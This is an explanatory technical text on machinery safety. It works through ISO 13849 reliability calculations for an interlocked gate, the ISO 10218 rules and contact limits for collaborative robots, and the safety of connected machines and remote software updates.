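For the gate's switch, the designer starts with its B10D value, the number of operations after which 10% of such switches have failed dangerously. Suppose this is 2,000,000, which is the standard's typical value for a position switch with a separate actuator (a tongue on the gate that slides into the switch). The gate opens 12 times an hour, 16 hours a day, 240 days a year, which makes 46,080 operations a year. The formula gives:

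MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year) = 2,000,000 / 4,608 ≈ 434 years

The factor of 0.1 comes from treating a part that wears out as if it failed at a constant rate. At 46,080 operations a year, a tenth of the switches will have failed after about 43 years. With a constant rate λ, the share that has failed by time T is 1 − e^(−λT), which reaches 10% when λT is about 0.1. The mean time to failure, 1/λ, is therefore about ten times 43 years, or 430 years.

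The figure of 434 years describes how often switches fail during the 20 years for which the standard normally assumes the control system will be in use, not how long a switch will last. At this rate, about 4.5% of switches would fail dangerously in those 20 years. After 43 years, wear would make them fail much more often than the constant rate predicts. A switch with a B10D of 100,000, which the standard assumes for some contacts that may not open reliably, would reach that point after just over two years, so the user would have to replace it that often.

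The designer has to cap the MTTFD of 434 years at 100 years. A single channel without monitoring has a PFH of practically 1/MTTFD, so the PFH here is 1 / (100 × 8,760 hours) = 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is level c, the highest level that Category 1 allows, but the gate needs level e.

### Adding a second switch

The designer can fit a second switch and have the controller compare the two whenever the gate moves. If they disagree, the controller keeps the arm off until someone repairs the fault. The standard has a table of PFH values for each category. The values are calculated from *Markov models*, which track how likely a system is to be in each combination of working and failed parts. Omron's *パフォーマンスレベル* ("Performance level"), part of a Japanese technical guide, reprints the table. With an MTTFD of 100 years for each channel, the values are as follows.

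| Arrangement | Diagnostic coverage | PFH | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch, Category 1 | None | 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ | c |
| Two switches, Category 3 | Low (60%) | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | d |
| Two switches, Category 3 | Medium (90%) | 4.29 × 10⁻⁸ | e |
| Two switches, Category 4 | High (99%) | 2.47 × 10⁻⁸ | e |

A second switch with 90% coverage therefore makes dangerous failures about 27 times less frequent. A rough calculation shows where the remaining ones come from. If β is the share of failures with a common cause and T is the 20-year period of use in hours, then:

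PFH ≈ βλ + (1 − DC) × λ² × T

The first term covers events that disable both switches at once. The second covers cases where one switch fails unnoticed and the other fails later. With β = 0.02, λ = 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ and DC = 0.9, each term comes to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, and their total is close to the figure in the table.

Raising the coverage from 90% to 99% almost eliminates the second term but does not change the first. If β were 10% instead of 2%, the first term alone would be 1.14 × 10⁻⁷, and the gate would drop to level d. Once the monitoring is reasonably good, making the two switches different from each other may help more than monitoring them more closely.

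One switch with two sets of contacts costs less than two switches and protects against a contact that fails to open. However, both sets depend on the same actuator, and if that breaks off, neither will detect the open gate. ISO 13849-2 therefore limits a single position switch to level d, however many contacts it has. The 2023 edition of part 1 similarly rules out level e if the only argument for it is that certain faults cannot happen.

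Wiring can also weaken the monitoring. Some designers connect the switches of several gates in series to save inputs on the controller. If one gate's switch has failed and someone opens another gate, the second gate's signals can hide the fault. ISO does not allow level e for such chains unless extra contacts identify the faulty switch.

The switches are only the first part of the safety function, so the designer still has to add the PFH of the logic and of the contactors that cut the power. If these contribute 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, the total is about 7.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is still level e.

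### Are the figures too precise?

Reliability values given to three significant figures are more precise than the data behind them justify. Laboratories may determine the B10 value of a pneumatic valve by testing as few as seven valves and taking the number of cycles at the first failure. This value covers all failures. If nobody knows how many of them are dangerous, the designer assumes half are and doubles B10 to get B10D, the value for dangerous failures. Although contactors had not changed, the 2015 edition lowered their typical B10D at rated load from 2,000,000 to 1,300,000 because the committee now assumed that 75% of their failures were dangerous.

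Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that the simplified treatment of common causes can be "justified empirically, but not scientifically", and that PFH is a theoretical value that cannot be used to infer how often accidents will happen. They note that replacing an unreliable but closely monitored part with a more reliable one can push the average diagnostic coverage into a lower class. ISO has since published a technical report, ISO/TR 13849-3, with formulas that designers can use instead of the table, and notes that different methods can give different PFH values.

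Even the way a designer divides up the system can change the result. Suppose the gate has one switch, one relay and one contactor, each with an MTTFD of 434 years. Treated as a single channel, they have a combined MTTFD of 145 years, which the cap reduces to 100, giving level c. If the designer treats the same hardware as three separate subsystems, the cap reduces each MTTFD to 100 years, and the three PFH values add up to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is level b.

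The main reply is that the levels are broad and the simplifications mostly err on the safe side. For the single switch on the gate, the true B10D could be 461,000 instead of 2,000,000 without changing the calculated PFH, because of the cap. It could fall to about 175,000, less than a tenth of the assumed value, before the switch dropped to level b. The procedure also rounds diagnostic coverage down to the bottom of its class.

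This answer works well for the component data, but less well for the values that designers choose by judgement. Two switches with 60% coverage miss level e by about 1%, and with 90% they reach it easily, so the result depends on which value the designer picks from the list. The figures are useful for comparing designs, and show that a second channel helps far more than a better switch, but they are much less useful for deciding a case close to a boundary.

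### Failures that have no rate

PFH covers only *random hardware failures*, such as a worn contact or a broken spring. A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in specification, design, manufacture or use, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. For example, fine dirt can settle in the gaps of a hydraulic valve and make it stick if it stays in one position for too long. Choosing a valve with a better B10D value would not solve this, but switching the valve regularly would. A designer might also forget that cutting the power can make a raised load fall.

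All software failures are systematic, because programs do not wear out. Suppose an error in the controller's program leaves the arm running if someone opens the gate within a second of pressing reset. The failure will occur every time someone does this, on every machine with that program. How often the failure occurs depends on how often workers do this, which no endurance test of the controller can reveal. If both channels run the same program, both will fail at the same moment.

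Counting errors does not give a failure rate either. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software. One of these errors might never matter, while another might disable the gate's protection on the first day.

The standard sets requirements for the software's development process rather than its failure rate. Developers follow a simplified *V-model*. On the way down the V, they write a specification, design the system and its modules, and write the code, checking each result against the previous step. On the way up, they test the modules, test the complete program on its hardware, and validate it against the original specification.

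The requirements get stricter as the performance level rises. At level c, a programmer may write the specification and a colleague may review it. At level e, the project manager might write it and someone more independent, such as the head of hardware engineering, might join the review. A code review is enough at the lower levels, but at d and e the developers should also trace how data and control pass through the program. They look, among other things, for production software that can override a safety signal. For example, if the program lets the arm run when the gate is closed *or* production requests a movement, a production request can move the arm while the gate is open.

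Restricting what programmers can do also helps. Many safety programs are written in restricted languages and only connect ready-made blocks that are already validated. The 2023 edition allows a shorter V-model for these programs. Developers can also write different software for each channel to reduce the risk of a shared error, and the standard then relaxes some of its software requirements by one level.

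The United Kingdom distrusted this approach and voted against the 2006 edition. BSI explained in its foreword to the British version that the document might lead to complex programmable systems with "inappropriate safety performance". The 2023 edition gives much more detailed guidance on software. To prevent systematic failures, it also requires a functional safety plan that sets out who does what, from specification to later modification. But good procedures are indirect evidence, because a careful team can overlook an error.

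### Checking the finished system

*Validation* checks whether the finished control system does what the specification requires and whether the specification suits the machine. Until 2023 the validation requirements were in ISO 13849-2, which many designers knew less well than part 1. ISO then moved them into part 1 with little change, to make clear that validation belongs to the design process.

Validation includes analysis and at least a functional test of each safety function, whatever the category. For the gate, the analysis would cover the circuit, the PFH calculation, the software documents and the reasons for ruling out any faults. The testers would open the gate while the arm is moving and measure how long the arm takes to stop. They might also disconnect one switch to check that the controller detects the fault and prevents a restart. This test can reveal that a wiring mistake has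 left the second switch with no effect, which the calculation would not show.

Part 2 remains as a reference for validators. It lists safety principles, well-tried components and faults that a designer may exclude. In the draft of its next edition, ISO requires a documented justification for each exclusion and warns that a well-tried component can still fail. The draft also adds guidance on *soft errors*, in which radiation, for example, flips a bit in memory without damaging the chip. These can look like software errors, but they occur at random, so designers can estimate their rate and include it in PFH.

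DGUV reports that the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. The V-model would be hard to apply to a neural network that detects people, because developers cannot check its learned parameters line by line against a specification. Such a network would need other evidence, perhaps statistical.

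## How are people protected when they work next to robots?

An interlocked gate protects people by keeping them away from a moving arm. It can't protect a worker who has to share a workbench with a robot, such as one who fits the screws on gearboxes while the robot places the lids. ISO 10218, the type-C standard for industrial robots, covers both arrangements. TC 299 published a new edition of the standard's two parts in February 2025, and the European Union cited both in its Official Journal in September 2026.

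The previous edition, from 2011, named four ways for people and robots to work together but gave few technical details. ISO/TS 15066 supplied the details in 2016, and most of its requirements are now in part 2 of the standard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts clause by clause.

### The arm, the application and the cell

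ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* is for robot manufacturers. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, made up of the arm, its controller and the means of programming it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) is for *integrators*, who turn the arm into a working installation. It defines a *robot application* as the arm together with its tool, the workpieces, the program and the supporting equipment. A *robot cell* also includes the safeguards, the space they protect and any obstacles that affect the risk.

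Nelson Shea (2025) points out in *Warning! Explicit Content* that a robot cell does not need a fence, because scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead. She chairs the working group behind the standard and works for Universal Robots, which makes arms for such cells. She also warns that companies that buy an arm and install it themselves may not realise that part 2 of the standard applies to them.

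Many manufacturers sell light arms with rounded edges as "collaborative robots" or "cobots", but neither part of the standard uses the term. ISO explains that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. A robot application counts as collaborative if it shares a safeguarded space with a person during at least one task.

Much of the risk from a robot arm comes from things its manufacturer never sees. If a gearbox plant replaces its plastic lids with sheet-metal ones, contact that was harmless may now cut a worker, even though nobody has changed the arm. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) warn in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that believing cobots are inherently safe is dangerous because it can lead to inadequate controls.

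The integrator therefore has to assess the whole application. The new edition relies on ISO 12100 for the general method but lists 22 kinds of task to consider, up from ten in the 2011 edition. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the additions include commissioning, software integration and disposal.

### Two classes of robot

The 2011 edition set the same requirements for a desktop arm as for one that lifts car bodies. The new part 1 has two classes. A robot belongs to Class I if it meets all three of these conditions:

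- its moving parts have a mass of 10 kg or less
- its tool point cannot move faster than 250 mm/s
- it cannot exert a force of more than 50 N.

All other robots are in Class II. The conditions apply to what the arm can physically do, so a manufacturer cannot qualify a faster arm for Class I by limiting its speed in software. Safety functions need only performance level b in Class I, but generally need level d in Class II.

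*New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) traces the 50 N limit to a study of pain thresholds at the University of Mainz. This force is below the pain threshold of every body part studied. Spread over 0.5 cm², it produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is also below the pain thresholds. However, the final drafts were unclear about the test, giving the minimum contact area as 0.5 cm² in one place and 1 cm² in another.

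A Class I application can still be unsafe despite these figures. If the integrator fits a pointed tool with a tip of 1 mm², the same 50 N produces 5,000 N/cm², fifty times as much. This application may need level c or d, which the arm's own controls might not provide. Ferraro and colleagues show that combining a level b stop in the robot with a level c stop in the tool gives level b at most if the integrator does not know each stop's failure rate. The integrator can add an independent safety function outside the robot's controls or choose an arm with a better control architecture. Either could use up much of the money saved by choosing a simpler robot.

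### A level for each safety function

The 2011 edition generally required level d with a Category 3 structure, unless a risk assessment justified something else. The new part 2 lists the safety functions of a robot application and gives each a default level. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* includes these examples:

| Safety function | What it does | Status | Default level |
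|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions when someone presses the button | Mandatory | c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | Mandatory | d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop | Required under certain conditions | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the speed at or below a set limit of no more than 250 mm/s | Mandatory | d |

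The emergency stop has the lowest level because it works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time. Designers should therefore not rely on it as the main protection. A protective stop acts automatically, for example when a worker steps through a light curtain.

IBF Solutions calls the annex with this list informative, but the contents page of ISO's part 2 marks it as normative, meaning it contains requirements. Designers can still depart from a default level if they do and document a more comprehensive risk assessment. A designer who wants a lower level might, for example, have to judge whether a worker could dodge the arm, and defend that judgement.

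Part 1 also relaxes one requirement on structure. Ferraro and colleagues report that robot manufacturers may now use a Category 2 system at level d if its PFH is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is less than half the maximum that level d normally allows. But part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, and Nelson Shea expects every manufacturer to have gaps to fill.

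### Guiding the arm by hand

The new edition has three methods for collaborative applications: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The 2011 edition had a fourth, in which the robot stopped and stayed still while a person was in its space. The new edition keeps this as a safety function called *monitored standstill* but no longer classifies it as collaboration.

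In *hand-guided control*, a worker moves the arm with a handle or another guiding device. At the gearbox bench, the robot might bring a heavy housing to the edge of the shared space and stop. The worker then takes the handle and steers the housing into position while the arm carries the weight. Once the worker has let go and left the space, the robot can continue automatically.

The worker controls the movement and can see where the arm is going. A *three-position enabling device* adds protection by letting the arm move only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the worker lets go or squeezes hard, as a frightened person might. Ferraro and colleagues note that Class II robots always have this device, while the integrator may have to add one to a Class I robot. The switch responds only to the person holding it, so a colleague on the far side of the housing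 needs other protection, such as a scanner or a layout that keeps people out.

### Keeping a safe distance

*Speed and separation monitoring* lets the robot move while people are nearby, as long as it can stop before anyone reaches it. A sensor such as a laser scanner monitors the distance, and the robot slows down or stops when someone gets too close. The necessary distance depends on how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot stops.

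The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066 and, as Hartmann and colleagues report, is now in a normative annex of part 2. If the robot brakes at a constant rate, it becomes:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + ½ × v_r × T_s + allowances

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, from the moment a person comes too close until the robot begins to brake, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. The allowances cover errors in the measured positions and the distance a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.

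Suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed usually assumed in machinery safety. The robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, and the allowances total 0.30 m. The second column of figures shows the result if the robot's speed and stopping time both double.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s, stops in 0.3 s | Robot at 2 m/s, stops in 0.6 s |
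|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 2.22 m |

The braking distance quadruples, but the person's own movement is still the largest part of the total. Slowing the robot therefore helps mainly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. With the same braking rate, a robot at 0.25 m/s would need about 0.61 m of separation, nearly half of it allowances. This is too far for a worker who has to fit screws right next to the arm, so the method suits tasks in which people only occasionally come close.

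Slow sensors also increase the required separation distance. For the robot at 1 m/s, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because the person and the robot both keep moving.

The calculated separation is accurate only if the inputs are. Someone running at 3 m/s would need a separation of 1.75 m instead of 1.19 m. The stopping time also depends on the load and on how far the arm is extended. Part 1 therefore requires manufacturers to measure stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach, unless the robot has safety functions that limit them. Integrators must tell users the stopping distances and the number of people for whom they designed the application.

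### Limiting the force of a collision

*Power and force limiting* allows the robot to touch someone but keeps the contact mild enough not to injure them. IBF Solutions reports that this method has become much more important in recent years and that cobots using it usually work without a traditional fence. The standard distinguishes *transient contact*, in which the robot bumps a body part that is free to move away, from *quasi-static contact*, in which the robot traps the body part, for example by pressing a hand against a bench.

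ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for both kinds of contact across 29 body regions. Zanella and colleagues explain how to turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. After first contact, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At this moment the force is greatest, and the spring has stored all the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost. This gives:

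½ × μ × v² = F² / (2k), so v = F / √(μk)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue and v is the speed at which the robot approaches. The *reduced mass* μ combines the effective masses of the robot, m_R, and the body part, m_H:

μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H)

For transient contact with a hand, ISO/TS 15066 sets a force limit of 280 N and treats the hand as having a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 12 kg, the reduced mass of the hand and robot is 0.571 kg. The highest permissible speed is then 280 / √(0.571 × 75,000), or about 1.35 m/s.

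The 2025 edition does not change this result, because it kept the limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. They are now in an informative annex of part 2, but they carry more weight than "informative" suggests, because the main text refers to them and requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

ISO/TS 15066 derives the speed limit by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the tissue absorbs all the lost energy. Critics have called this unrealistic, since people and robots bounce apart to some extent. Zanella and colleagues reply that the assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any rebound begins, so the rebound cannot change the limit.

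The speed in the formula is the robot's speed relative to the worker's hand, so if the hand moves towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot may move at no more than 0.85 m/s.

### Sharp edges and trapped hands

The 1.35 m/s figure applies to a free hand and a broad, smooth surface. A sharp edge concentrates the same force on a small area, so there is also a limit on pressure. The pressure limit is stricter whenever the contact area is smaller than the force limit divided by the pressure limit.

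If the pressure limit for a hand were 400 N/cm², for instance, it would be stricter than the force limit for contact areas below 0.7 cm². An edge that touches 0.2 cm² of skin would be allowed to exert at most 80 N. Integrators can reduce the pressure by rounding off edges, enlarging contact surfaces or padding them. They also have to consider the workpiece, since even a smooth arm may be holding a part with sharp edges, such as a sheet-metal lid.

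Zanella and colleagues suggest that a larger contact area should allow a higher force, so doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² would double the permissible speed. This holds only while pressure is the stricter limit. Beyond that point, the force limit applies regardless of contact area. IBF Solutions notes that the force limit is usually the relevant one for contact with the arm itself or with padded surfaces.

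A trapped hand changes the calculation more because it cannot recoil. It behaves as if it had infinite mass, so μ rises from 0.571 kg to the robot's full 12 kg. Under ISO/TS 15066, the force limit also falls by about half if the contact lasts half a second or longer. The table shows the effect on the permissible speed.

| Contact with the hand | Force limit | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Free hand, broad surface | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
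| Free hand, edge of 0.2 cm² (illustrative pressure limit) | 80 N | 0.39 m/s |
| Trapped hand, brief contact | 280 N | 0.30 m/s |
| Trapped hand, lasting contact | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |

ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for trapped body parts but does not change the masses in the model. Zanella and colleagues argue that designers should change the masses too, and the table suggests they are right. With only the force limit lowered, the formula would allow about 0.68 m/s for the trapped hand, more than four times the speed in the last row. The motors can also keep pushing after the arm has lost its momentum, so the robot has to detect the contact and limit its force as well as move slowly.

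It is often better to remove the place where a hand could be trapped. If the integrator moves the bench so that the arm never comes close to a hard surface, a worker's hand can recoil when the arm hits it, and the robot can work much faster. This is inherently safe design, the first of the three steps in ISO 12100.

### How heavy is a robot arm?

A robot's effective mass in a collision is less than its total mass, because the parts near the base hardly move when the arm swings and contribute little to an impact at the other end. ISO/TS 15066 uses a simple estimate of half the mass of the moving parts plus the full mass of the load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 12 kg.

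Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this estimate was often too cautious, but in some positions of the arm it was too low. A more accurate value depends on the position of the joints and the direction of the collision:

m = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

The vector u gives the direction of contact, the matrix M describes the inertia of the joints, and J relates the movement of the joints to that of the contact point. A controller that continuously calculates the arm's effective mass can slow the arm only where that mass is high. If the arm has spare joints, the controller can also choose a posture that reduces the effective mass in the direction of a likely collision.

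Halving the robot's effective mass from 12 to 6 kg raises the speed limit only slightly for contact with a hand that is free to move, from 1.35 to 1.38 m/s, because the hand is so light. Even an infinitely heavy robot could move at 1.32 m/s. But if the hand is trapped, the same halving raises the limit by about 40%.

The small effect for a free hand also shows a weakness in the model, which covers only the first peak in force. A very heavy robot still has most of its energy after that peak and could throw the worker's arm aside or push it into something else.

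The effective masses of body parts are estimates too. ISO/TS 15066 uses 2 kg for the forearm, rather than its anatomical mass of about 1.4 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the thigh, it uses a whole body weight of 75 kg because a standing person cannot pull a leg away freely.

### Where the contact limits come from

Much of the data comes from the Mainz study, which finished in 2014. Researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body using *algometry*, in which a device presses on the skin with increasing force until the person reports pain. The test surface was flat metal with rounded edges and an area of 1.4 cm². Earlier recommendations from the German accident insurers provided further measurements and criteria for forces with a low risk of minor injury.

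The onset of pain is a cautious limit because blunt pressure usually causes pain before it causes injury. Before 2016, robotics researchers often used limits from car safety research instead, which were based on how much energy the body can absorb before irreversible damage. Those limits may help prevent severe injuries, but workers need a stricter limit if a robot bumps them several times a day.

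The sample is a more serious weakness. A group of 100 people contains, on average, only one person from the most sensitive 1% of the population, which is too few to learn much about such people. Healthy adults may also differ from workers with arthritis or an old injury. ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces with working adults, so the limits were not meant for children or hospital patients.

The study also used only slow contact, whereas a collision is fast. To get limits for collisions, ISO/TS 15066 multiplies the limits for lasting contact by at least two. Zanella and colleagues consider this consistent with the experimental evidence, but the speed limit is proportional to the factor. If the right factor for a hand were 1.5, the speed limit would fall from 1.35 to about 1.01 m/s.

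Newer experiments address some of these problems, and Zanella and colleagues describe three. One measured force thresholds in controlled impacts, and another examined how the contact area and the distribution of pressure affect pain. The third distinguished the onset of pain from the most pain people could tolerate, and reported statistical distributions for several body regions instead of a single limit for each. An integrator could use such distributions to see how many people a given limit protects.

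ISO/TS 15066 states that its limits come from a restricted set of data and may change. Its planned successor, ISO 15066-1, will also cover contact with moving machine parts other than robots. TC 199 has worked on a technical report, ISO/TR 21260, with data on contact between people and moving machinery. In mid-2026, ISO listed ISO 15066-1 as a newly registered project without a working draft, so the existing limits will probably remain in use for some time.

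### Measuring the real contact

Because the model simplifies the robot and the body, integrators have to check the finished application. They have the robot strike or press on a measuring device whose spring and padding imitate a part of the body, then compare the readings with the limits. An informative annex of part 2 describes the procedure, and ISO has published a separate document on test methods. The new edition also requires a specific assessment of contact with the face or head.

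The integrator has to choose which contacts to measure. At the gearbox bench, the worst one might occur when the arm lowers a lid onto the housing while the worker's fingers are on the rim. If nobody thinks to test that contact, the danger will go unnoticed even if the other tests go well. Hartmann and colleagues suggest using simulations to find the critical points, which would also reduce the number of physical tests.

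They expect the measurements and documentation to raise engineering costs, even for simple applications, and possibly to discourage companies from using collaborative robots where people and robots do not need to share a space. Discouraging such uses need not be bad. If the robot could place all the lids before the worker fits any screws, a fence or a scanner would protect the worker without relying on pain thresholds, and the arm could run faster.

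## How are connected machines and software changes kept safe?

A worker's safety at the gearbox bench depends partly on data. The separation distance is set for a certain load on the arm, and the contact limits are set for a certain shape of lid. The load and shape data may come from another department's database, and the robot may receive new software over a network. The integrator's original assessment can therefore become wrong without anyone touching the machine.

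TC 184, the automation committee, writes many of the standards for exchanging such data. Most of these standards are not about safety, but some protective measures depend on them.

### Common models and digital twins

ISO 10303, often called STEP, is a family of common formats for product models. One part, AP242, describes the product, and another, AP238, describes the steps for machining it.

ISO 8000 covers data quality, such as whether a parts catalogue is complete and uses terms consistently. A chart in ISO's *TC 184/SC 4 Industrial Data* (2024) shows it applying to every stage of a product's life, from concept to retirement. Other standards cover *interoperability*, the ability of systems to work together. For example, the ISO 16100 series sets requirements for the interfaces between manufacturing software tools.

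ISO 23247 is a framework for digital twins in manufacturing. Part 2 of ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2021) divides a digital twin system into four layers, called domains. Here is how they might apply to a robot that drills holes in aircraft wings.

| Layer | What it contains for the drilling robot |
|---|---|
| Observable manufacturing | The physical robot, its drill and the wing |
| Device communication | A controller that collects data from the robot and sends it commands |
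| Digital twin | Software models of the wing and the drilling process, which incoming data keep up to date |
| User | The people and planning software that use the models |

Part 4 of ISO's *Automation systems and integration* (2021) describes a cell with four such robots. When a wing arrives, the software fetches its model and works out which holes need drilling. It divides these holes among the robots, simulates the work to check for collisions, and translates the plan into the robots' programming language. As the robots drill, they report their movements and finished holes, and the software updates the models.

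The collision check protects the robots and the wing but not a technician who has walked into the cell, because the technician is not in the model. The cell therefore still needs its safeguards. ISO lists collision avoidance in changing surroundings as a subject for future work.

Delay is another reason not to rely on the twin for protection. ISO lets the application determine how often the twin must synchronise with the real machine. If the data are half a second old and the robot moves at 1 m/s, the arm may be half a metre from its position in the model. That error hardly matters when the twin is only listing finished holes, but someone could be injured if the twin had to keep the arm away from people.

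### Where safety depends on data

Suppose a gripper and its workpiece together weigh 10 kg, and the database stores the number 10 without a unit. If the robot's software reads this as pounds, it will use a load of 4.5 kg and underestimate how long the arm takes to stop. If the arm needs 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3 to stop from 1 m/s, the separation distance from the earlier formula should be 1.40 m instead of 1.19 m. People could then come 21 cm too close before the scanner triggered a stop.

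ISO recommends that methods for exchanging digital models include ways to check their syntax and meaning and to validate their contents. If a database lists a gripper's weight as 10 with no unit, the entry would pass a syntax check because 10 is a valid number, but a check on meaning would catch the missing unit. If someone had fitted a heavier gripper without updating the database, only validating the contents against the real gripper would reveal the error.

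A safety assessment applies to a particular configuration of hardware, software and settings, so people need to know what is installed. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires a machine to be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, legitimate or not. Records of safety software versions uploaded after the sale must remain available for five years after each upload.

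The draft of ISO 12100 similarly includes the safety software version and the values of safety-related parameters among a machine's markings. This works well for software that rarely changes, but if updates are frequent, showing this information on a screen would be more practical than marking it on a metal plate.

### Safe machines can form an unsafe system

Two machines that are safe separately may be dangerous together. ISO 11161, a TC 199 standard, covers this problem and assumes that each machine already meets its own safety standards. Its 2007 edition advises treating a group of connected machines as a "whole new and different machine".

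When machines are connected into one system, the integrator is in charge of the system's safety strategy. The integrator may be an engineering company, one of the machine suppliers or the factory itself. It has to check that each machine's place in the system matches what its supplier intended. For example, a guard that was high enough may be too low if stairs are added beside it, and a new conveyor may block the route that maintenance staff were supposed to use.

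Each supplier knows only part of the system, so hazards between machines are easy to miss. The 1994 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Automation Systems* (2003) reproduces, already required safety measures to be coordinated where machines interact, including machines from different suppliers.

The integrator divides the system into *task zones*, in which people can work safely while the rest keeps running. Control Engineering's *Exploring the updated safety standard for integrated manufacturing systems* calls this the biggest benefit of dividing a system. Stopping the whole system whenever anyone opened a gate would be simpler, but in a large factory it would halt production many times a day. ISO's 2024 draft of the next edition adds that short stoppages and quick restarts also help safety, because they give workers less motive to defeat the protective measures.

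Every gate, light curtain and emergency stop then needs a defined *span of control*, meaning the part of the machinery it stops. The integrator also has to protect the interfaces where materials or people pass between zones.

The new edition will also apply when someone modifies an existing system, but the revision has been slow. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia records that ISO deleted an earlier attempt in September 2023. ISO registered a final draft in December 2025.

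### A conveyor and a robot

For example, a conveyor might deliver metal castings to a robot. A powered pusher moves each casting to a pick-up point, where a sensor detects it. When the robot takes the casting, the sensor signals that the point is empty, and the pusher delivers the next one.

The conveyor's supplier fitted a fixed guard to keep hands away from the pusher. The integrator removes part of this guard so the robot can reach in, which leaves the pick-up point inside the robot's fence. Opening the gate in this fence stops only the robot, so the pusher can still move.

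| Event | Robot | Pusher |
|---|---|---|
| A casting jams at the pick-up point | Cannot pick it up | Waits, because the sensor detects a casting |
| A technician opens the gate | Stops | Still waits, with its power on |
| The technician lifts out the casting | Remains stopped | Starts, because the sensor reports an empty point |
| The next casting arrives | Remains stopped | Crushes the technician's hand |

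No component failed in this accident, so more reliable ones would not have prevented it. The conveyor is programmed to treat an empty pick-up point as a sign that the robot has taken the casting, which was reasonable as long as nobody could reach the castings.

It is also normal for the pusher to start by itself. EU law allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human intervention, as long as this does not create a hazard. Whether a restart is hazardous can depend on the machine next to the one restarting. Axelent, which makes machine guards, describes the unexpected restart of one part of a system as one of the hardest risks to deal with.

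The integrator could first try to remove the hazard, perhaps by using a pusher too weak to injure a hand. If that is impossible, the gate's span of control has to include the pusher. Opening the gate would then stop both machines, and neither could restart until someone closed the gate and pressed a reset button outside the fence. The reset button on the conveyor's own control panel must not override this.

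The integrator might also reprogram the pusher to wait for a message that the robot has taken the casting. This would make the accident less likely, but it would not be enough on its own, because only ordinary control software would be stopping the pusher from moving too soon.

The draft of ISO 12100 sets a general rule that when one zone has stopped so that people can work in it, no function in another zone may create a hazard there. The European Union likewise requires that stop controls be able to stop related equipment if its continued operation would be dangerous.

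Connecting the gate to the pusher lengthens the safety function because the signal has to pass through the robot's safety logic, a network link and the conveyor's safety logic. In the earlier calculation, a gate with two switches had a total PFH of about 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the link and the second controller add 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, the total rises to 1.03 × 10⁻⁷, and the function drops from level e to level d.

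### Remote control and software updates

The draft of ISO 12100 has new clauses on controlling and updating machines remotely. Someone at the machine normally has to activate remote control, and the remote operator cannot override local control. An emergency stop or any other safety function triggered at the machine takes precedence over remote commands. If the remote operator relies on a camera to check that nobody is in danger, the video system is a safety function.

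A remote update can create a hazard through its content or its timing. ISO gives the example of an update that changes the expected state of an interlock from locked to unlocked. The connection might also fail halfway through an update, or someone might be inside the machine without the remote technician knowing. The draft therefore requires that:

- suitable protective measures are working during the update
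- a lost connection does not cause a hazardous situation
- any equipment that the update does not need is in a safe state
- changes to safety-related parameters go ahead only after confirmation that they are acceptable and create no hazard
- the people affected know about the update before it starts
- the instructions reflect any changes.

Updates that can affect safety also need validation, but the clause does not specify who has to confirm or validate an update, or how much of the original testing they have to repeat. Testing a single gate may be enough after a change to its settings. It is much harder to know what to retest when an update replaces a large program.

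An attacker could make the same dangerous changes deliberately. PFH cannot measure this risk, because an attacker can seek out a combination of conditions that would almost never occur by chance. ISO instead requires several layers of protection, such as restricting access to software and settings, controlling remote access and locking ports. Its examples also include isolating the machine from all networks, but that would rule out remote updates.

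ISO/TR 22100-4, a technical report from TC 199, gives machine manufacturers more detailed guidance on IT security threats that could affect safety. IEC 62443, a series of standards, sets security requirements for industrial control systems. It divides these systems into zones by security need, so its zones may not match the task zones of ISO 11161.

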